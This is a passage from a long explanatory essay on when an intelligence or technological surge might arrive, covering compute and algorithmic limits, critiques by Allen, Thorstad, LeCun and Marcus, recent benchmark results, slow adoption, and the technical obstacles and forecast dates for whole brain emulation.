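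If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a freeze in compute would stop old discoveries from gaining value but would not reduce the value of new ones. Another advance as good as the transformer would still give its full benefit at today's scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to test how much gains depend on scale, by comparing progress at several fixed compute budgets, but leaves the test for later work.

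Researchers also need compute to make discoveries. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. AI systems that do research need chips as well. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding assistants had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the supply of chips were frozen, each additional AI system doing research would leave fewer for experiments.

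Nobody has measured how well extra researchers can make up for missing compute, and one attempt that Cunningham and colleagues cite was inconclusive. The answer matters a lot in their model. If the numbers of researchers and chips both stay fixed, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes about 41 years with AI feedback at their estimate of 0.56, and about 900 years without AI feedback. The 6.3-year figure holds only if the feedback reaches the self-sustaining level of 1 or something else, such as more staff, maintains the pace.

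A total freeze could therefore delay AI by decades, even if AI needs only 1,000 times more effective compute. But the freeze would have to last for most of that time, and a shortage alone is very unlikely to cause that, because factories would keep replacing old chips with better ones. If chips improved by 30% a year, developers could buy 30% more compute each year without spending more.

### If AI needs far more

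The table compares three kinds of slowdown for different requirements. In the column for flat spending, compute grows 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model from Whitfill and colleagues. The last column uses the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress, 1.5-fold a year, which comes from small models. The figures are illustrative.

| Effective compute needed | Years if both keep growing | Compute frozen, algorithms 3-fold | Flat spending | Compute frozen, algorithms 1.5-fold |
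|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 | 17 |
| 1 million times | 5.1 | 13 | 31 | 34 |
| 1 billion times | 7.7 | 19 | 47 | 51 |

Even without a ban or a war, flat spending would delay AI by about 26 years if AI needs a million times today's effective compute, and by about 13 years if it needs a thousand times. If compute were frozen but algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a 30-year delay would occur only if AI needed about 10²⁴ times today's effective compute, which is implausible.

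The column in which both keep growing is too optimistic for the larger requirements, because spending could not keep multiplying for that long. A forecaster who expects AI to need a billion times more effective compute should already expect it later than that column implies, so a slowdown in spending would delay it by less than the table suggests.

The physical limits leave a good deal of room for growth before spending has to level off. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be about 400 times as large as Grok 4's. Algorithms improving threefold a year for four more years would multiply that by 81, increasing effective compute about 32,000 times in total. If a thousandfold increase is enough, AI could arrive before power, chips or data run short. If a millionfold increase is needed, developers would probably still fall short when spending levels off, and the rest of the increase could take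 decades.

No one can reliably estimate how much effective compute a surge would require. Epoch AI's researchers can project how large a training run will be in 2030, but not what the resulting system will be unable to do. The calculation also assumes that more effective compute would supply everything AI lacks. If AI instead lacks an idea, forecasters can't use spending on chips to predict when a surge would come.

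## The difficulty of building machine intelligence

Developers with plenty of chips might still be unable to build human-level AI, and how long that lasts depends on the kind of difficulty they face. The first kind Bostrom describes is a long series of manageable steps, which only takes time. If human-level AI needs ten more ideas, and each takes three years and can be found only after the one before, then it is thirty years away.

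Extra time helps much less with his second kind, the error-intolerant system. Nobody can build one by trial and error, because the builders learn little from a failed attempt about what to change.

Some writers think complex technology runs into this second kind of difficulty. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that attempts to make a complex system safer often backfire because the safety equipment adds new ways for the system to fail. Hiring more guards for a site, for example, raises the chance that one of them will help an attacker. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made a similar argument about software. Bostrom finds problems with all these arguments.

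Large hand-written programs come close to the second kind, since one wrong character among millions of lines can crash the program. Neural networks tolerate errors much better, because training them is itself trial and error on a huge scale. A trained network usually works almost as well if someone deletes a few of its connections.

### The Age of Failed Dreams

Vinge worried about software long before neural networks dominated AI. In an online discussion with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he ranked possible futures by likelihood. He thought the most likely was a very fast surge from huge numbers of small, connected computers. The second most likely was no surge at all, because "we never figure out how to get beyond software engineering".

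At a computing conference in April 2005, Vinge (2005) suggested a "counterpoint to Moore's Law", which he credited to Murphy. The best possible software, on this rule, improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power:

S = k log H

S is the software's effectiveness, H is the hardware's power and k is a constant. Every doubling of H adds the same amount to S, so if a thousandfold increase in hardware adds ten units, the next ten units take another thousandfold increase.

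In Vinge's 2007 scenario, the Age of Failed Dreams, software projects fail, demand for better hardware falls and chips stop improving. Some of the software failures are dangerous. Human air traffic controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once.

Once chips stop improving, materials science stagnates too, partly because its researchers relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest. People have superb entertainment and gigantic databases, but lack the software to make proper use of the data. Human-level AI never arrives, and neither do technologies that needed something like it, such as molecular assemblers.

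A problem with AI software therefore also delays uploading, which needs better computers. The stagnation could also sustain itself, because without new machines researchers would be less likely to discover the software that would bring customers back. Vinge did not say how long the stagnation would last, but a chip industry that had lost its customers and dismissed its engineers could easily need decades to recover.

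So far the first step has not happened. Developers have found uses for almost any amount of computing power, and demand for AI chips exceeds supply. They found these uses by moving beyond software engineering, much as Vinge had suggested they might. In his more optimistic 2005 scenario, programming became a matter of evolution or training, and he named neural networks as one method for which hardware might finally be good enough.

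The later steps could still happen if AI disappoints customers and investors stop paying for better chips. But AI systems would already be doing a lot of useful work when the slump began, so demand would be unlikely to disappear completely.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued that the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They expected that at the end of the century, at least 55 years after Kurzweil's date of 2045, people would still be wondering whether the surge was near.

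AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks down Allen's argument that the software for human-level AI was unlikely by 2045, whether it came from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Brain science advances through irregular discoveries, and he saw no sign that it was speeding up exponentially. To duplicate a brain, people would need to know how its parts behave as well as where they are. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covers Allen and Greaves's comparison with birds, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of their anatomy alone. They also thought AI research was far from its goal and not improving exponentially.

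AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, objects that slow progress and a long way to go do not show that researchers will miss a particular date. The argument lacks the measurements needed to show this, namely how slow the progress is and how far there is to go.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he had adapted. Kurzweil's main argument was that the brain's basic design has to be fairly simple because the genome holds so little information about it. The human genome contains about 800 million bytes, which compress to roughly 50 million because so much of it repeats, and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. On this view, the brain repeats the same patterns many times and learns the rest. In an earlier talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil had said that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too,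 so he did not expect powerful hardware to sit idle for lack of software.

Biologists cannot yet work out from the genes how a brain grows, so a short genome does not make a brain easy to understand. But Kurzweil was right that a short set of instructions can produce something very complicated. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, published a program of about 600 lines that defines and trains a small language model. Nearly everything the finished model can do comes from its training data.

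Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected more generally that people can simulate systems they do not understand, so the surge need not wait for a science of the mind. Cannon was thinking of brain scans, but his point has so far applied better to AI. Developers built language models from scratch and got much further than Allen expected, though they still cannot explain in detail how those models work. Brain science contributed little to the recent progress, so Kurzweil was also partly wrong about where the software would come from.

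### Results from 2025 and 2026

Three tests show how quickly AI has improved at difficult tasks with clear goals.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, released March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, very hard mathematics | About 5% (best score, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
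| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Most of the tasks used to measure time horizons are software tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

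METR can no longer measure the best systems well. It warned in May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable because its current set of tasks has too few long ones. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is therefore only a lower limit. Nobody can tell from these data whether the trend has since continued, sped up or stalled.

The mathematics scores also come from imperfect tests. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of its problems, so the two scores in the table come from slightly different sets of problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, later solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

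ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark most relevant to the old complaint that AI cannot cope with anything new. A player enters a small game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the day it launched, the ARC Prize Foundation also tested it with software that included OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory, and it scored 99.9%. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

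Several difficulties have clearly been smaller than predicted. Programmers did not need to write out the rules of language or common sense, or to wait for a theory of the brain. AI systems are also no longer each limited to one narrow job, as they were when Allen was writing.

AI agents still struggle with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers gave a similar result. Two papers are a small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. The failure is still informative because the agents had the technical skill but fell short in deciding how to use it and judging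 whether their answers were good.

AI does much better on problems whose answers a computer can check. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-verified proofs. OpenAI warned that the unverified results could contain errors. If judgment is much harder to train than skill at checkable problems, a system could far surpass people in mathematics and still need them to direct most other research.

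### From matching people to causing a surge

AI that matched people at every kind of mental work would not automatically cause a surge. A first generation that was no better than people at designing AI might make slow progress towards the next.

The amount of computing power an AI needs to run also matters. UNESCO counted about nine million researchers worldwide in 2018. If an AI as good as one researcher ran on a single H100, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 could run about 20 million copies and more than triple the research workforce. If each copy needed a thousand H100s, the same chips could run only 20,000, increasing the workforce by about 0.2%. With the supply of computing power tripling each year, going from 20,000 copies to 20 million would take a little over six years, or about three if the programs also became three times as efficient each year.

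Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person. He argues that such growth is so unusual that anyone predicting it needs very strong evidence. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even with a doubling every two years. In a model in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it takes less than 18 months.

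One of Thorstad's reasons is that research gets harder over time. For example, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the problems themselves are harder for anyone who works on them.

He also expects bottlenecks like those Amdahl's law describes, as well as physical limits. Better hardware depends on mines, factories and power stations, which people cannot make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Transistors have little room left to shrink.

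Thorstad's last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains, as in the rule Vinge quoted. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but Thorstad doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

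Thorstad finds the arguments for an intelligence explosion weak. Chalmers assumes that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing had a relatively small advantage in intelligence over an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, and that Turing also had a talent for design that many equally intelligent people lacked.

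Bostrom's argument is more detailed. He writes the rate at which intelligence improves as

rate = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort and recalcitrance is how much effort each improvement takes. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to stay low for a while. The first upload, for example, could be simplified to run faster, and others could be added. Thorstad accepts that the first improvements might come quickly, but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long enough.

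Thorstad's argument about performance is the easiest to answer. Chess ratings are logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds. Thorstad also invited his opponents to offer a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR published one in 2025, the time horizon. It doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows three- to eightfold a year. Effective compute grows perhaps fifteenfold a year, so performance lags behind the inputs, as Thorstad says, but it has grown far faster than a logarithm would.

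Bottlenecks are a better argument against a surge, but one may still be possible. If AI could speed up nine tenths of the work in research, research as a whole could go up to ten times as fast, and thirty years of progress would take three. That would be a surge even if no machine ever became a thousand times more intelligent than a person. Bottlenecks would prevent a surge only if a much larger share of the work, perhaps half, could not be sped up.

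Diminishing returns might lengthen the time between human-level AI and a surge, or lead to gradual progress with no surge. Thorstad gives no date. If a surge required a thousandfold gain in intelligence, and intelligence doubled every two years, the surge would come about twenty years after AI matched people.

### A missing idea

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta until late 2025, thinks developers are improving the wrong kind of system. He says in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. People learn how the world works mostly by watching it and acting in it, and text records only a little of that knowledge. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as there is in the text used to train a large language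 model. He wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the physical world and use those predictions to plan.

His favourite evidence is driving and housework. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and a ten-year-old can clear a dinner table the first time someone asks, while engineers have struggled for years to get robots to do either. The rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against his view, since systems built on language models learned to handle unfamiliar games. He could fairly answer that a game on a small grid is much simpler than a kitchen.

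If LeCun is right, all the leading laboratories have the same problem, and more chips will not solve it. In 2024 he told Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. The 25-year wait for neural networks is a possible precedent, but much of that time was spent waiting for computing power and data, which are now plentiful. One missing idea therefore suggests a delay of perhaps ten or fifteen years. A thirty-year delay would be more likely if several ideas were missing and researchers had to find them in order.

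### Systems that fail too often

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable in cases unlike their training data. He thinks AI also needs explicit rules and symbols, like those in ordinary programs. His predictions have sometimes been too pessimistic. He published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and the systems have improved greatly since. But in September 2026 he still disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*.

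High scores can hide a serious reliability problem. If a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

P = (1/2)^(t/h)

where h is its 50% time horizon. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in 2025 that this simple formula fitted METR's early results fairly well. The table applies it to a system with a horizon of 16 hours.

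| Success rate needed | Longest task it can do | Years until it can do 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 0 |
| 80% | 5 hours | 0.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 2 to 4 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 3 to 5.5 |

The last column, which assumes that horizons keep doubling every four to seven months, is probably optimistic. METR's first estimates for GPT-5, which used an older set of tasks, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80%, a wider gap than the formula gives. Some mistakes may also have causes that more training does not remove.

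Karpathy's view is more cautious than the one in the table. He worked on driverless cars at Tesla, and in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still a decade away* he describes a "march of nines", in which going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. Six driverless cars completed a DARPA contest on mock city streets in 2007, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of one American city. A similar gap between demonstration and dependable use would delay AI by ten to fifteen years, though software is easier to test safely than cars. A thirty-year delay would require reliability to stop improving with present methods, which would be another case of a missing idea.

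### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI's large economic effects to take decades even if AI research does not slow down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish advances in AI methods from the products people build with them and from the much slower changes in how people work. Companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn, and people test new tools slowly in fields such as medicine, where a mistake can kill someone. Their main precedent is the switch of factories to electric motors. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but factories gained little in productivity for about forty years.

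Recent data mostly fit this view. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, reaching 80% would take about ten years, and using AI for something is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan, September 2026).

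If AI matched people in 2030 but the rest of the economy took forty years to adapt, the surge would come around 2070, 25 years after Kurzweil's date of 2045.

However, the precedent may not hold for AI that is more capable than people. Factory owners had to work out how to reorganise their factories around electric motors, while a sufficiently capable AI could plan the reorganisation itself, or run a new company with no old practices to change. AI developers can also adopt their own systems immediately and use them to build better ones, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them.

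But a technological surge also requires new machines, medicines and materials, which take experiments, factories and permits. AI could shorten much of that work, but not a trial that follows patients for five years. Trials and permits would also delay inventions by uploaded engineers. Slow adoption could therefore delay the surge whether AI or uploading came first, while a missing idea in AI could delay only the AI route.

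## What uploading still requires

Uploading would not depend on finding a missing idea in AI, but it has difficult problems of its own. Researchers would have to preserve the brain before the scanning, reconstruction and running that Bostrom described, and afterwards check that the copy behaves like the original.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it. A model that only matches outputs is another kind of AI, so it would not be a separate route to the surge.

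### How much detail a copy needs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) lists eleven levels of detail at which someone might copy a brain, and estimates the computing power needed for most of them. The table shows six of these levels. Its last column converts each estimate into a number of H100 chips, each of which performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ suitable operations a second.

| What the model represents | Operations per second for a human brain at normal speed | Roadmap's date for a $1 million machine | H100 chips |
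|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 15 |
| Individual neurons that fire, and their synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 15,000 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 150 million |
| Small molecules in each part | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 150 billion |
| Proteins in each part | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 1.5 trillion |
| Every molecule separately | 10⁴³ | 2111 | – |

The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Participants mostly expected that a successful emulation would need to model at least individual neurons and synapses, and perhaps the electrical activity and small molecules inside them. The most detailed version would take ten million times as much computing power as the least detailed. Enough chips already exist for the least detailed version, but they cost hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with the roadmap's forecast of $1 million by 2019. The most detailed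 version would need thousands of times more chips than the world has.

Newer estimates fall near the lower end. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 online post written with help from an AI system, starts from a model with five compartments per neuron, which needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The roadmap's figure of 10²² is much higher because the roadmap divided each neuron into thousands of parts. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so a program that skips them could reduce the post's figure to 10¹⁸ or less. Memory then becomes the limit, since the computer has to store the state of about 170 trillion synapses. The post concludes that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s.

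An upload running on 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour, about 200 times as much as a highly paid professional. If computing per dollar keeps improving by 30% a year, the two would cost the same after about twenty years. The post also estimates that an upload could think at most about five times as fast as a person, because all the chips have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time.

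In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, and the processors spent much of the run waiting for data from one another. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a more detailed model of the mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Neither model copied a particular brain's connections. The Fudan group guessed them from an MRI scan much too coarse to show a single cell.

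### Preserving and scanning a brain

Preservation is the step closest to completion. In 2018 a team led by Robert McIntyre won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation for preserving a pig brain. They pumped a fixative through its blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, then cooled it for long-term storage. Electron microscope images showed well-preserved connections throughout. Fixation stops electrical activity and can lose small molecules, so preservation would be less complete than it looks if uploading turned out to need either.

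A fixed brain doesn't decay, so scanning can take years. The usual method is to cut the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells to about twenty times its width, so that an ordinary light microscope can show the synapses. With this method, researchers can also stain particular proteins in several colours to identify the type of synapse, whereas electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry.

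The largest samples mapped at this resolution are still tiny. The MICrONS project scanned a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, is 0.00007% of a human brain and contains some 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that people had fully checked only 104 of those neurons.

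A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. The estimates below, based on the 2026 post, show how many years one microscope would need to image it.

| Method | Mouse brain (500 mm³) | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscope | 80 | 190,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, current method | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 7 | 16,000 |

With the fastest method, 16,000 microscopes could image a human brain in a year. They would cost $1 billion to $2 billion, and 1,000 to 2,000 people would have to process 1.2 million blocks of tissue. But nobody has yet combined the faster optics with the fine resolution required, and each extra round of staining would add time and money. The images would fill more than a zettabyte, or a billion terabytes. Even compressed a hundredfold, to ten exabytes, they would cost about $2.4 billion a year to store online.

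### Tracing the wires

Reconstructing the wiring means following each neuron's branches through thousands of images. Software does most of this, but it sometimes cuts one neuron in two or joins two together, and people have to find the mistakes. Schons says checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. Experts on the human sample spent only about 3.5 hours per neuron, probably because most of the neurons extended beyond the sample's edges.

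Checking 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours at 3.5 hours each, or more than 3 trillion at 40 hours each. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program that reduces human checking about 80-fold. That would still leave 4 billion to 43 billion hours, or a year's work for 2 million to 21 million people. Another thousandfold reduction would bring the job within reach of a large company. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, hopes to help by giving each neuron its own combination of coloured proteins, so that software can match separated pieces of the same neuron.

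The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm diagram, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Mapping a human brain for around $1 billion would require a cost of one cent per neuron. The cost has halved about every five years on average since 1986, and at that rate it would take about 70 years to get there. Schons expects much faster progress because software is taking over the checking. He estimates that a first complete mouse map would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a first human one about $100 billion. The human figure is about a seventh of what the four largest cloud companies plan to invest this year, so cost alone would not rule out a human map.

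Nobody knows how many errors an upload could tolerate. A method that identified 99% of synapses correctly would still get 1.7 trillion wrong in a human brain. Yet 40% to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex that both behave normally. Some mistakes may therefore do little harm to general abilities but could still damage a particular person's memories or skills.

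### From a wiring diagram to behaviour

In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord followed in 2025, with about 166,000 neurons. Philip Shiu at Berkeley and his colleagues turned the female map into a working model with a simple rule for each neuron:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

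V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ is its resting value, τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away, and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant explains that little of this model came from measurement. The map supplied the connections and the number of contacts between each pair of cells. Another program predicted from the images whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and every neuron had the same threshold and timing.

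The model was still informative. When the researchers activated its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its mouthparts. They then used light to switch on some of the predicted intermediate neurons in living flies, and found that only some of the predictions were correct. But they kept most of the virtual brain silent to prevent interference, and the model could not learn or fly.

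In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the brain model came from Shiu's work and that Eon had not yet released its own contribution, the link between brain and body. Engineers had to add things that the wiring diagram doesn't contain, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that the model reproduces a fly's own control of its body. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years, although nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain.

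The best reason to doubt uploading is the worm *C. elegans*. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes critics who ask how anyone can hope to emulate a larger brain when there is still no convincing digital worm. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm (2024), simulates 136 neurons in a virtual body. The simulated worm crawls towards food in a realistic zigzag but cannot learn.

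A shortage of recordings is part of the explanation. A worm twists as it moves, and researchers have never recorded more than about half of its neurons at once. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict neural activity up to about twenty seconds ahead. They estimated that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

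A wiring diagram also leaves out some of the signals between neurons. Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from how the diagram predicted. Neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which can reach cells they don't touch. The worm has more than 300 of these, and current models leave them out.

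### The bottleneck that could last for decades

Of the remaining problems, scanning looks the easiest to solve with money, because people can build more microscopes. Measuring what neurons and synapses do is harder because it requires a living brain. Researchers can record about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but light scatters in deeper tissue and electrodes damage whatever they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

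The way around this is to infer what a synapse does from its shape and proteins. Scientists would learn the rules in small animals, where they can also measure what synapses do, and apply them to scans of larger ones. Schons calls this approach speculative but surprisingly underexplored. It requires knowing which details matter, and researchers might not find out for decades. Candidates include neuropeptides, direct electrical links between neurons, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that failed to stain an essential protein would have to start again with another brain.

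Learning is probably the hardest part. A neuron's immediate response to a signal takes milliseconds, and physiologists understand it fairly well. Synapses change strength over minutes or hours, and new connections form over days or weeks. Nobody can watch these changes at high resolution throughout a living brain, because the most detailed methods kill the tissue. Sleep, hormones and drugs also affect them. An upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might talk sensibly for a few minutes and then become confused or unable to remember anything.

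This matters for the surge because a copy that cannot learn would make a poor researcher. Schons also expects the first human emulations to combine data from many people, so they would not have any one person's memories. Such a mind might have to learn engineering from the beginning, which would again require the right learning rules.

Good results in small animals would show progress on the bottleneck. A model built only from a scan of an animal's brain should predict how that brain responded, while the animal was alive, when researchers switched particular neurons on or off. A stricter test would involve memory. Suppose a laboratory trains twenty flies, each to avoid one of two smells, and sends their brains to a second team that doesn't know which fly learned which. If all twenty emulations avoid the right smell, the probability that this happened by chance is about one in a million. The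 emulations should then learn new smells at a normal rate and remember them for days. Finally, the same rules for turning a scan into a model would have to work in a mouse without recordings of most of its neurons.

No model has come close to passing such tests. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field lacks standard tests, although a benchmark published in 2025 compares predictions of neural activity in larval zebrafish. Researchers have spent more than $10 million since 2019 recording about 70,000 neurons in one of these fish and then scanning the same brain. Schons thinks that with about $100 million, researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. If well-funded teams still can't emulate a fly's brain by the late 2030s, a human upload by mid-century will look very unlikely.

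### Estimates of the date

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) estimates when uploading might arrive by generating 100,000 random futures. For each one, Sandberg draws a level of detail for the emulation, centred roughly on the electrical activity inside neurons, and a hardware budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He fits past computing data with curves that eventually level off. Serious work on scanning begins at a random date within thirty years of 2014 and typically takes about a decade. The time needed to understand the scans varies much more, with a standard deviation of thirty years. Uploading arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

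A quarter of the successful futures reach uploading by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. In 20% of all futures, computers never become powerful enough, so the overall chance of uploading is about 20% by 2053, 40% by 2064 and 60% by 2080. These figures assume that a brain can run on a computer and that scientists can eventually interpret a scan. Sandberg calls much of the input his own guesswork.

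Hardware is the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the successful futures, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Robin Hanson objected in *Computing cost floor soon* that the cost of computing stopped falling too soon in an earlier version of the model. The budget limit also looks low now that single companies spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres. Both points make hardware less likely to cause a delay and neuroscience more likely to.

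Neuroscience could also be the last requirement met, without much warning. Computers would have been getting cheaper while brain science seemed stuck, so people could run thousands of uploads as soon as the problem was solved. The surge would be late but very sudden. If hardware comes last instead, people will see working models of smaller brains for years beforehand, and the first human upload may need a billion-dollar computer.

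*Will We Hit a Wall?* (Alstott, 2014) warns that most forecasts include only some of the technologies uploading depends on, and that slow progress in one of the others could delay uploading. Sandberg's model, for example, has no separate requirement for recording from living brains. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) names tiny probes for that purpose as one of the two greatest uncertainties, but still concludes that uploading would most likely arrive within fifty years.

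### If AI is late

Advanced AI would probably speed up uploading a great deal. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that uploading would take roughly another year, possibly longer, after AI surpasses people. AI could trace the neurons, design the experiments and improve the models. It could not hurry the chemistry of preparing tissue, which takes weeks, or the growth of neurons for experiments, which takes one to three months. Someone would also have to build thousands of microscopes and test the method on mice before destroying a human brain.

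Schons is more sceptical, because the work has dozens of steps that depend on one another and many involve handling tissue. He estimates that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this optimistic and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer.

If AI would shorten the work on uploading from decades to a few years, uploading is much less useful as a fallback than it first appears. By the time AI could help, it would already have made uploading unnecessary for a surge. If AI were late, brain researchers would have to work without it, so uploading would be late too. Forecasts that assume help from advanced AI therefore can't show how soon uploading would come if AI failed.

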